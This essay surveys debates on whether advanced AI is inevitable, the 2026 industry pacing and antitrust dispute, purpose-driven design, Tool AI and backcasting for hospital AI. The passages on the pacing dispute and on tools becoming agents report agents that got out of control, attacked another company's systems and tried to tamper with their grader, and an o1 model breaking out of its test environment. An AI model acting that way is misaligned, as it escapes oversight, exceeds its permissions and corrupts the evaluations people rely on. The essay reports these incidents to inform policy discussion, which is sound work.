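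Drago's main historical example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised wind and solar power for a long time while neither could compete with coal. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth with every doubling of the total number ever made, so ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, cut the price by 89 per cent. That fall depended on people buying the expensive early panels, which few would have done without subsidies. Solar power is thus very like the technology in Arthur's model that starts out worse but improves faster. Drago's figure of nearly half of all electricity for renewables is too high for the world as a whole, where the share was about a third in 2024, but even a third is a large change.

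The example shows that governments can change the order of technologies and the form of an industry, but not that they can do without a technology that has no rival, since solar panels produce the same electricity as a coal plant. The argument therefore depends on its fourth step, that nothing can compete with full automation. Barnett and colleagues illustrate this claim with cleaning. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone.

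Drago expects a large market for AI that helps people do their jobs, because workers will pay to stay employable, and thinks serving so many customers would help these products improve quickly. The argument relied partly on the poor performance of autonomous agents in 2025, and that part is much less convincing now that agents finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Even if such tools would be preferable to autonomous agents, Drago admits there is no guarantee they would win, and warns that the chance may not last, because ordinary people will have less to spend once AI has replaced many of them at work.

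*Water Above the Ocean*, a blog post by a self-described technodeterminist, takes a position between the two. It accepts that technology shapes society, so that rice farming, which needs shared irrigation, encourages different institutions from wheat farming. But it argues that an expected outcome can be held off for a long time, as glaciers keep some water out of the ocean for a million years and the Amish still live without much modern technology. Its better argument is that routes to the same end can differ greatly. The United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to leave British rule eventually, but Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. Even if full automation is equally certain, how fast it comes and who controls it still matter a great deal. The post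 also acknowledges that delay can do harm, since holding up self-driving cars, for example, would lead to more deaths.

### What would count against either side

Mechanize's essay ends with an invitation to apply for a job, and Drago sees a contradiction in recruiting people to bring about something inevitable. The two are consistent, because it can matter when an inevitable thing happens. A doctor can reasonably treat an infection that would clear up by itself so that the patient recovers sooner. The advertisement shows that Mechanize has a stake in the argument, but so does Drago, whose company builds AI meant to work on behalf of individual users.

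Drago's more serious charge is that nothing could refute Mechanize's thesis. If people do without a technology, defenders of the thesis can say that the technology's advantage was not decisive, or that people will build it later. Barnett and colleagues exempt nuclear power because it had substitutes, and cloning because its benefits come too slowly. These exemptions are sensible, but they made them after they knew the outcome. They could fix this by stating a rule in advance, for instance that no technology able to raise a country's output by a tenth within ten years will stay unused for twenty years after somebody shows that it works.

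The belief that people can steer technology has the same weakness. According to Drago, steering takes effort, capital, foresight and a culture that thinks it is possible, so a believer can blame any failure on a lack of one of these. Believers, too, should say beforehand how much effort should be enough. The table gives examples of how each of the four claims could fail for AI that can do almost any job. Its dates and thresholds are illustrative.

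| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Somebody will build it | Several companies know how to build it, and none has done so 20 years later |
| It will come before reliable ways to control it | Independent testers confirm such methods while the AI still falls short of people in many jobs |
| It will come by 2035 | It does not exist at the end of 2035 |
| It will replace workers rather than assist them | Most large employers still rely on people ten years after AI could do their jobs more cheaply |

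We also cannot predict from history alone how well countries or companies will cooperate. Barnett and colleagues draw their cases from a world of rival states and firms, and better ways to make and check agreements would change the incentives they assume in their third step. In September 2026, several AI companies began publicly discussing such an agreement.

### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

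On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had got out of control during a test. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, puts their number at about 1,200. Hundreds of them attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the agents also tried to tamper with the program grading them. OpenAI briefly paused some of its training and the work on its next model, Astra, but GPT-6 Astra was in public use by October.

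Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic would bring in evaluators without waiting for other companies. Amodei thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. The plan is meant to change when advanced AI arrives and what form it takes, on the assumption that companies will build it, so its outcome would neither prove nor refute Mechanize's claim about whether such AI will exist.

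The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind voiced support the same day. That created a legal problem, because the Sherman Act, an 1890 US law, bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. An OpenAI executive said the companies could work together on safety without a waiver, as Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports.

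On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies. They argued that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable and that companies are not allowed to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several laboratories, about "intense competitive pressure" not to do so (Hindustan Times, *'Violates antitrust laws'*). If that statement is right, competition makes the only kind of slowdown the plaintiffs allow unlikely. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, but left open whether there had been an illegal agreement (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI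 Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

Most of the competition lawyers consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Some thought courts could already tell real safety cooperation from a cartel by examining its effects on competition. Another doubted that judges may weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

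Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was also suspicious. He said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him and describes a possible model, a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The statement covers technical warnings but does not clearly extend to agreements about how fast to develop AI or when to release it.

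*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that President Trump rejected a proposed slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. Trump's reason is the competitive pressure that Mechanize describes. The antitrust obstacle, by contrast, comes from a law that Congress could change. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly argues that regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, and concludes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. That conclusion is too broad, because rules can shape what companies build without being able to stop everyone from building AI.

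By December the companies had taken some smaller steps. On 29 September six of them, including the chipmaker Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal monitoring and outside auditors. It is voluntary and sets no deadlines or penalties, according to the newsletter *Incumbent Advantage*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and that the United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. He now wants a law limiting how fast AI can improve itself, but still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* disputes that a pause is infeasible and argues that the American lead over China is large enough to make that risk manageable.

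It will be hard for outsiders to tell whether any of this slows AI down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, supported the plan but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. Product releases would then become less frequent while the models inside the laboratories improved as fast as before. Evaluators with full access could see the difference, but *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that the laboratories have so far given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

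## The case for designing AI to a stated purpose

Amodei's plan is about how fast companies should improve AI, and a separate argument is about what they should build. Purpose-driven design means first deciding what an AI system is for, and for whom, then choosing its size, generality and autonomy to fit. The developers of the leading models have mostly worked in the opposite order, training the most capable model they could afford and then looking for uses for it.

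Writers defend purpose-driven design in several ways, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. Several designs for advanced AI were feasible, or still are.
2. Different designs would lead to different long-run outcomes.
3. The first design that people manage to build is not reliably the best.
4. Early choices are hard to undo.

They conclude that people should settle what AI is for before they scale it up.

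Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, made a short version of the argument in 2024. Grace argued that care might be worth more than speed even if AI posed no risk of killing everyone, which is what most people who want to slow it down fear. Grace's reason was that today's systems shape the next ones, so different starting points may lead to very different futures. If the first AI at about the human level were a brain emulation (a working computer copy of a brain), Grace would expect events to go differently than if it were a model like GPT. People who insist on speed are in effect asking for the first future they can reach, even if there are better ones.

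### Testing the premises

Brain emulation was never a feasible alternative. In 2024, the largest adult brain for which scientists had a complete wiring diagram was a fruit fly's, with about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Less ambitious alternatives were clearly feasible, because people built some of them. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was already beating every rival method in 2020, the year OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through its API.

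The claim about long-run outcomes is harder to defend, because very different designs can lead to the same outcome. A general model can write a narrow program on request, and engineers can combine many narrow programs into something fairly general. A world that began with either might have both after twenty years. Grace expects lasting differences because each generation of systems influences the next, but that influence could fade, as the influence of early draws does in some urn models.

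Some choices are also harder to undo than others. A company can replace its chips within a few years, and a hospital can change its software at some expense, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them.

The first workable design may not be the best, but looking for a better one isn't necessarily worthwhile. Suppose two designs each have a value between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Taking the first gives 50 on average, while comparing the two and always picking the better one gives about 67. Picking correctly only 60 per cent of the time gives about 53, and someone who can't tell them apart still averages 50, after spending time on the comparison.

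All four premises can therefore be true while the conclusion is false. The conclusion also depends on two unstated premises. People must be able to judge designs better than chance before building them at scale, and the benefits of comparing designs must outweigh the drawbacks. Most of the serious objections are about these two premises.

### Six traps in the pursuit of AGI

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong when a field leaves its purposes vague. It describes six traps and argues that the pursuit of AGI makes them worse.

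| Trap | What happens |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People talk about AGI as if they agreed on what it is |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to experiments that no result could count against |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present political or ethical choices as technical ones |
| Goal lottery | Money, circumstances or luck select a goal that has too little merit of its own |
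| Generality debt | Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off difficult decisions |
| Normalised exclusion | Affected people and experts from other fields have no say in the goals |

The goal lottery extends Hooker's idea of a hardware lottery from methods to aims. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI more specifically as systems able to generate at least 100 billion dollars in profits. A cheap test that prevented a common disease might do more good than a system for selling advertisements but make much less profit.

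Their historical example is the long neglect of neural networks while industry invested in expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by human specialists. The example is awkward for anyone who wants purposes to come first, because expert systems had very clear purposes, such as diagnosing blood infections or checking that a customer's computer order included all the right parts. Neural networks were the approach that later turned out to be general.

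Generality debt takes its name from technical debt, the shortcuts in software that take more work to fix later. Suppose a hospital buys a general AI assistant without deciding whether it is for drafting letters, summarising records or advising on doses. The managers avoid some difficult discussions. Two years later, staff use it for all three, and nobody has tested its advice on doses for children. When the assistant makes a mistake, the hospital can't tell whether the system failed or a doctor misused it, because nobody defined proper use. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a product meant to work anywhere has no standard conditions to test.

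The hospital could avoid this debt without buying a smaller model. It could choose three uses, test the assistant on each and block the rest. This is a reason to state a purpose before using a system, which is a weaker demand than stating one before training it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They reply that AGI appeals to people because it unites the field behind one vision, while they want the field to have many specific goals. They also argue that the term now carries too much hype for a careful definition to help. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, but that goal is at least as vague as AGI, and every AI company could endorse it without changing what it does.

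A single grand goal can also make other concerns look trivial. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, cites Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that AI is more likely than people to solve the climate problem. The institute also relied on a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Those doubts look less justified now, but the institute's criticism of Schmidt's reasoning doesn't depend on them.

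### Four choices and one protein model

Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025) identifies four choices about the direction of AI. Developers can aim for AGI or for tools that people use, automate existing tasks or create new ones for workers, and build large all-purpose models or models for one domain. Countries can compete or cooperate. The essay takes as its model for the better path the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who hoped in 1960 that people and computers would think together in close partnership. Work in that spirit led to the mouse, hyperlinks and the internet. To encourage more of it, the essay recommends a tax on digital advertising, a market in which companies pay for data, and an end to tax rules that favour machines over workers.

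The choices separate quite easily in practice, although the essay treats them as a package, arguing that a company that expects AGI will naturally build huge models and use them to replace people. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) describes how the mathematician Abhishek Saha used GPT-5.5 Pro, a large general model, to do weeks of routine work in a day. Saha felt more like the conductor of an orchestra than one of its players, which is close to what Licklider wanted. On the other hand, software that only reads handwritten addresses is extremely domain-specific, and post offices used it to replace sorting clerks. Taxes and how employers use AI probably matter more than model size to whether AI helps workers.

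The journalist Karen Hao makes the most direct case for small systems. In a March 2026 talk reported in MIT's *What's the right path for AI?*, Hao compared the term "artificial intelligence" to "transportation", which covers both bicycles and rockets. Hao wants more of the AI equivalent of bicycles, such as tools that save energy in buildings or forecast extreme weather, and thinks AI can provide its benefits without its present scale. Hao's main example is AlphaFold, a small model trained on carefully selected data about one problem.

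The numbers largely support Hao's description. The 2020 version of AlphaFold had about 93 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. DeepMind trained it for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips. Even at full speed, those cores could have done about 7.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time, roughly a fortieth of what GPT-3's training took. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

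But AlphaFold also depended on things that a small project could not have supplied. Biologists had spent about half a century working out the shapes of some 170,000 proteins by experiment and putting them in a public database. Few fields have anything similar. AlphaFold's design relied heavily on attention, the main component of the transformer, which came from research on machine translation. And the laboratory that developed AlphaFold had founders who wanted to build AGI and an owner that could afford to let them try. So although AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be enormously valuable, a world without the pursuit of AGI might not have had it as early.

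### Tool AI

Hao's main concerns are cost and benefit. Others want limits on AI because they think people could lose control of it. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes Tool AI, which developers keep controllable by limiting its autonomy, generality or capability. Aguirre judges a system by how many of these three traits it combines.

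| What the system has | Example | Aguirre's view |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy alone | A bot that bids in auctions | Among the least worrying |
| Generality alone | A small language model | Among the least worrying |
| Capability alone | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Among the least worrying |
| Two of the three | A very capable general system that only answers questions | More useful and riskier, so it needs careful management |
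| All three | AGI and anything beyond it | Nobody should build it until they can guarantee that it is safe |

Developers could still combine tools into larger systems that people can follow. When a tool acts on its own, Aguirre wants a guarantee with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for other dangerous machinery. The most ambitious guarantee would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off.

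Adopting Tool AI would require a much bigger change now than when Aguirre wrote the chapter, which describes people as central to the decisions of most AI systems at the time. The leading models now combine all three features to a large degree, so companies that adopted the proposal would have to give up something they already sell. Autonomy would be the easiest feature to limit, since the same model can either recommend an action or carry it out.

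### Why tools tend to become agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a distinction between tools and agents in 2011, using Google Maps as his example of a tool. Both work out which action would best serve some goal. A tool then shows the answer to a person, who may ignore it, while an agent takes the action itself. Karnofsky thought that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps, and that this would make it far safer.

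Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons to doubt that it would stay that way. One is economic and follows from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up:

largest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the original time taken by the slow step)

Suppose an insurance clerk needs 54 minutes to prepare a decision on a claim, and a supervisor needs six minutes to check it. The check takes a tenth of the total time, so an AI that replaces only the clerk can make the process at most ten times as fast. If the AI needs one minute, the total falls from 60 minutes to seven. Making the AI instant would save only one more minute, while removing the supervisor would save six. As the AI gets faster, the check takes up a larger share of the remaining time, and removing the supervisor looks more attractive.

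The person may also stop contributing anything. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern estimates that by about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to try next. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became better than any person only after it played against itself and saw which moves won. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This argument holds for ability, but a buyer also wants to know what the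 system will do unsupervised.

Developers may not be free to build tools instead of agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. One such case is weak evidence, but a much larger incident occurred in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems.

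So far the market has behaved much as Gwern predicted, and companies now use the leading models mainly as agents. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler argued the opposite, that narrow AI services would win on economic grounds. Even so, law can preserve a human role for a long time. Autopilots fly airliners for most of each journey, but regulators still require two pilots, even though removing one would save airlines a lot of money. The rule has lasted because crashes are public and terrible and because every airline has to follow it. An insurance company that voluntarily kept its supervisors would have no similar rule to protect it from competitors that removed theirs.

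### What the bitter lesson was about

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the classic argument against building human ideas into AI. Looking back over 70 years of research, the computer scientist Rich Sutton saw that researchers repeatedly wrote their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and an approach that relied on more computing power eventually overtook theirs. Sutton found this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The methods that keep improving with more computing power are search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning.

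Nearly all the essay's examples are specialised systems, although people often cite it against specialised AI. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 could only play chess. The statistical speech recognisers that replaced hand-built models of the human vocal tract only recognised speech. In each case a general method won inside a system built for one purpose.

The 2024 version of AlphaFold is another example. DeepMind removed some of the geometry built into the earlier version and let the model learn more from data. This followed Sutton's advice more closely, and the system still only predicted the structures of molecules.

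The lesson does count against the hope that consulting experts can make up for a lack of computing power. The Prospect essay recommends training domain-specific models on data from the best and most experienced workers. A model can learn a lot that way, but AlphaGo's history suggests that it may end up only about as good as those workers unless it can also try things and see what succeeds.

Sutton's essay leaves open whether one general model will outperform many specialized ones. By 2026 there was much better evidence on this.

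### General models and the mathematics of 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, provided an early comparison between specialised and general AI systems. In 2024, two DeepMind systems built for mathematics reached silver-medal standard. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Google's general Gemini model reached gold-medal standard, reading the problems in ordinary English and finishing within the four and a half hours that pupils get.

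After that, AI began solving problems that no person had solved. OpenAI introduced its Astra model with ten solutions to open problems, and GPT-6 Astra was publicly available by October. In September, an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of seven problems for which an institute had offered a million dollars each. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

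The broadest evidence came on 6 October, when OpenAI published results on 372 problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that about 234 of these (63 per cent) were full solutions and that another 27 per cent settled special cases. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so its model made progress on about 9 per cent and fully solved about 6 per cent. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, which someone might find by searching through enough cases. Each result used very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars of computing. According to thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the model mostly worked from a single prompt, with no special program for each field.

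Broad training seems to have helped OpenAI's model solve mathematical problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a comment by the mathematician Roman Sauer, whose favourite trick was to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. The model used this trick in two problems that seemed to Sauer to have nothing in common. A model trained on only one of those areas might never have encountered it.

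These results refute some versions of the case for purpose-driven design. The Prospect essay questioned whether a jack of all trades could offer deep expertise, but a general model has now shown deeper expertise in mathematics than almost any person. Hao's claim that AI's benefits don't require its present scale is still true of protein structures and weather forecasts, but it is not true in general if these proofs count as a benefit.

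Results in mathematics are weaker evidence about everything else that general models do. Sauer's example shows the value of knowing all of mathematics, but it doesn't show that also knowing tax law and poetry helps. A fair test would compare OpenAI's model with an equally large one trained only for mathematics, and the published results include no such comparison. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* explains that its answers are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its mistakes. When a model advises a patient on whether to have an operation, it may not be clear for years, if ever, whether the advice was good.

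Narrow tools also did part of the work. The programming language Lean includes a proof checker that tests each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. In April 2026 a team at Carnegie Mellon University solved an open problem by combining code from language models with formal proof checking and SAT solvers, narrow programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. These combinations resemble the composite systems that Aguirre recommends, in which a simple, reliable part checks the work of a powerful but unreliable one. General models may also make Aguirre's most ambitious idea more practical. In 2025 engineers could prove safety properties only for quite short programs, whereas Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean.

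A proof guarantees only the statement as written. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes a website where volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems. Some agents produced valid proofs of the wrong statement because somebody had translated the question into Lean incorrectly. Stating a purpose for an AI system carries the same risk. The requirement that a person can switch a system off is fairly easy to state precisely, but "helps patients" is very hard to define that way.

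The mathematical results are a good example of the goal lottery. In a letter in September, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, warned that companies were using open problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians solve problems mainly to understand something. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that over 8,000 colleagues have since signed the letter. Companies may have chosen solved problems as the target because they are easy to count and make good publicity.

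*Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, quotes Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, who says AI's proofs obscure their ideas because companies train models to find answers, not to help people understand them. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two results. In July, Alpöge used AI to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians quickly understood and which showed them they had been approaching the problem the wrong way. A month later, AI made huge progress on Hadamard matrices, grids of plus and minus ones with special properties, but gave no indication of how it had done so.

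A company could train a general model to produce proofs that people learn from. The company would have to reward the model for something like how well a mathematician can use a proof's idea on a new problem, which is slower and more expensive to measure than whether Lean accepts the proof. The results of 2026 don't undermine this version of purpose-driven design, and even strengthen the case for it. It concerns what developers reward and test, and the model can be as large and general as they like.

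### Choosing a purpose, and the cost of waiting

Nobody can list the best purposes of a new technology in advance. Chip designers made GPUs for games, and Google's researchers invented the transformer for translation. A clear purpose also cannot make up for missing abilities. In the 1980s the US government spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which had three quite specific aims: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. It failed largely because the technology wasn't ready, although the AI Now Institute presents it as a warning against grand promises of general progress.

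These examples count against keeping one purpose for decades, but not against having a purpose that people expect to revise. The transformer's inventors had a clear purpose, a good way to measure success and an open mind about other uses. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would also spread computing power across many goals and approaches. In the earlier example with two designs, a funder who can't tell which is better could build small versions of both and find out. This works less well if one design shows its strengths only at a large scale, as the transformer did.

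Someone also has to choose the purpose. In a hospital, managers may want shorter waiting lists, doctors less paperwork and patients clearer explanations, and a single system may not serve all three equally well. Paola Ricaurte, a scholar who spoke at the same event as Hao, thinks technologies make sense only if they respond to the communities that will use them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want users, experts from other fields, people affected by the results and the workers who label training data to help set the goals. They point out that when nobody else sets the goals, companies do, guided mostly by profit. This is a good reason to doubt that leaving the purpose open is neutral. But a broader group might not choose better, and a badly run consultation could give more power to whoever has time to attend.

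Aguirre admits that cures for diseases would come later without AGI and that this is a real loss, but argues that almost everyone would still benefit if people waited until AGI was safe. That is reasonable for a delay of a year or two. But about 60 million people die each year, so over ten years some 600 million would miss the benefits, or about 7 per cent of the people now alive.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose faster progress would prevent a tenth of all deaths, so that a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. If that delay also lowered the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible, or that delay wouldn't reduce it, would count only the six million deaths. Grace's version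 of the argument sets extinction aside, so its case for the same delay would have to rest on how much better the eventual future would be, which is much harder to estimate.

Many purpose-driven projects would delay nothing. A health ministry can start adapting an existing open-weight model to draft letters to patients immediately, without making anyone wait longer for a cure. Only the proposals that would hold back more capable models cause such a delay, and they are also the only ones that address the danger Aguirre worries about most.

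## Backcasting from a desired future

People use backcasting to work out how to reach goals that need several slow changes in the right order. For example, a health ministry that wants public hospitals to stop depending on a few AI suppliers may have to change contracts, staff training and the law, and some of these changes take years to prepare. If the ministry only wants software that drafts letters, ordinary planning is enough.

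### From energy planning to public workshops

Backcasting came out of arguments about energy in the 1970s. Many American planners projected past growth in demand into the future and calculated how many large power stations would meet it. The physicist Amory Lovins instead started with a future energy system that wasted much less and relied increasingly on small renewable sources, then looked for the steps that would lead there. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, credit Lovins with the term "backward-looking analysis" in 1977. The Canadian researcher John Robinson coined "energy backcasting" in 1982.

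In Lovins's preferred future, the United States would use about 95 quadrillion British thermal units of energy in 2000, compared with roughly 160 if demand kept growing as planners expected. The actual figure was about 99. Lovins's figure was much closer than the conventional projection, but this is weak evidence for the method. Expensive oil and the decline of heavy industry also held demand down, and renewable sources supplied only about 6 per cent of the energy, far less than Lovins wanted.

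In 1990 Robinson published a more general procedure. The planner sets objectives, turns them into goals and limits, describes the present system, lists the outside factors the plan can't change, builds scenarios and studies their effects. By then, researchers were also starting to apply backcasting to water and transport, as interest in sustainable development grew.

At first, analysts usually described the desired future themselves. In the early 1990s, researchers in the Netherlands and Sweden began inviting companies, officials and citizens to help describe it, and in 2006 Jaco Quist and Philip Vergragt proposed a framework for this participatory approach. People may be more willing to carry out a plan they helped write, and they often know about obstacles that an analyst would miss. In a 2003 article, Robinson treated the exercise as a way for people to find out, through discussion, what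 future they want.

Kishita and colleagues counted 753 papers on backcasting published from 1973 to 2022. The papers vary so much that knowing a study used backcasting is not very informative. New variants keep appearing. For example, *Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026) combines backcasting with prefiguration, in which people try to live now by the principles of the society they want.

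### The procedure

Kishita and colleagues group the choices in a backcasting project under four questions, with 14 items in all. The table applies the questions to one of their examples, a Swedish study of transport.

| Question | What the planners decide | Swedish transport study |
|---|---|---|
| When is backcasting used? | The goal, the purpose of the project, the period, the scale, the subject and the partners | Cut greenhouse gas emissions from Swedes' transport by 63 per cent between 2018 and 2035 |
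| Which type? | Whether to concentrate on the goal or the path, who takes part, and whether to use numbers | Mainly the goal; researchers only; both numbers and description |
| How? | The order of the steps, and the tools | Set the goal, describe a future that meets it, compare this with current trends, and calculate |
| What comes out? | Visions or plans, learning, and practical effects | Pictures of 2035 and policy advice; too early to judge the effects |

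Kishita, Höjer and Quist had each helped to develop a procedure before they wrote the framework. Their procedures overlap enough to combine into six steps:

1. State the goal precisely enough for someone to check whether people have reached it, and decide whom to involve.
2. Find out whether current trends or ordinary planning would reach it. If they would, backcasting is unnecessary.
3. Describe a future that meets the goal, including how people live and work in it.
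4. Work backwards, asking at each point what had to change, how, and who changed it.
5. Write out the path in detail, with calculations where the data allow.
6. Agree on who takes the first steps, and follow up.

Simple arithmetic can be useful at the fifth step. To cut emissions by 63 per cent over 17 years, Sweden has to reduce them by about 5.7 per cent every year. If emissions stay level for the first five years, the required cut rises to about 8 per cent a year for the remaining twelve. Officials can compare these rates with the current rate of change, which is hard to do with a target for 2035.

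Following the steps does not guarantee that anyone will act on the plan. Of the two Dutch projects among the five examples, the one on sustainable lifestyles had no clear impact in the Netherlands, and the one on food produced proposals and further research but little action. Kishita and colleagues also acknowledge that they had not tested their framework enough, and they had not yet used it to design a new project.

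### Hospital AI, from 2040 back to 2027

Suppose the patients' group imagined earlier persuades the health ministry to adopt its goal that, by 1 January 2040, every public hospital should use AI that its staff can inspect and that no single supplier can withdraw. The country has 200 public hospitals. All the numbers here are illustrative.

The ministry first has to define "inspect". Even an engineer learns very little from looking at a model's weights, so the ministry takes inspection to mean knowing which version is running, testing it on the hospital's own past cases, and reading a record of what it did. The ministry also requires that a second supplier be able to take over within 30 days.

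Current trends probably won't lead to the desired future. A hospital that buys access through an API never holds the weights, and the supplier can change or retire the model. Open-weight models make the goal easier to reach, but a busy purchasing department may still choose whichever product is cheapest or performs best that year.

Contracts set one of the deadlines. If they last five years, a contract signed on the last day of 2034 runs until the last day of 2039, so the new terms have to bind every contract from 1 January 2035. Suppliers need time to prepare, so parliament should pass the law in 2033. It probably won't do that without evidence, so a few hospitals have to try out the arrangement before then.

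Staff set another deadline. Suppose each hospital needs two inspectors, or 400 in total, and a tenth of them leave every year. The number in post after n yearly classes of g graduates is:

inspectors in post = 10 × g × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

With 50 graduates a year, it takes 16 classes to reach 400. If the first class graduates in 2030, the country reaches its target in 2045, five years late. With 80 graduates a year, it takes seven classes, and the country gets there in 2036. A planner working forwards from next year's budget might well have chosen 50 and discovered in the 2030s that it was too few.

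The training course takes two years, so it has to open in 2028. Parliament votes on the 2028 budget in autumn 2027.

| Date | Milestone | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| January 2040 | All 200 hospitals can inspect and replace their AI | Some departments rely on features that only one supplier offers |
| 2036 | 400 inspectors are in post | AI companies pay them more |
| January 2035 | The new terms bind every new contract | Suppliers threaten to leave the country |
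| 2033 | Parliament passes the law | A new government has other priorities |
| 2030 to 2032 | Ten hospitals try out the arrangement and publish its errors and costs | The replaceable model is worse than the best commercial one |
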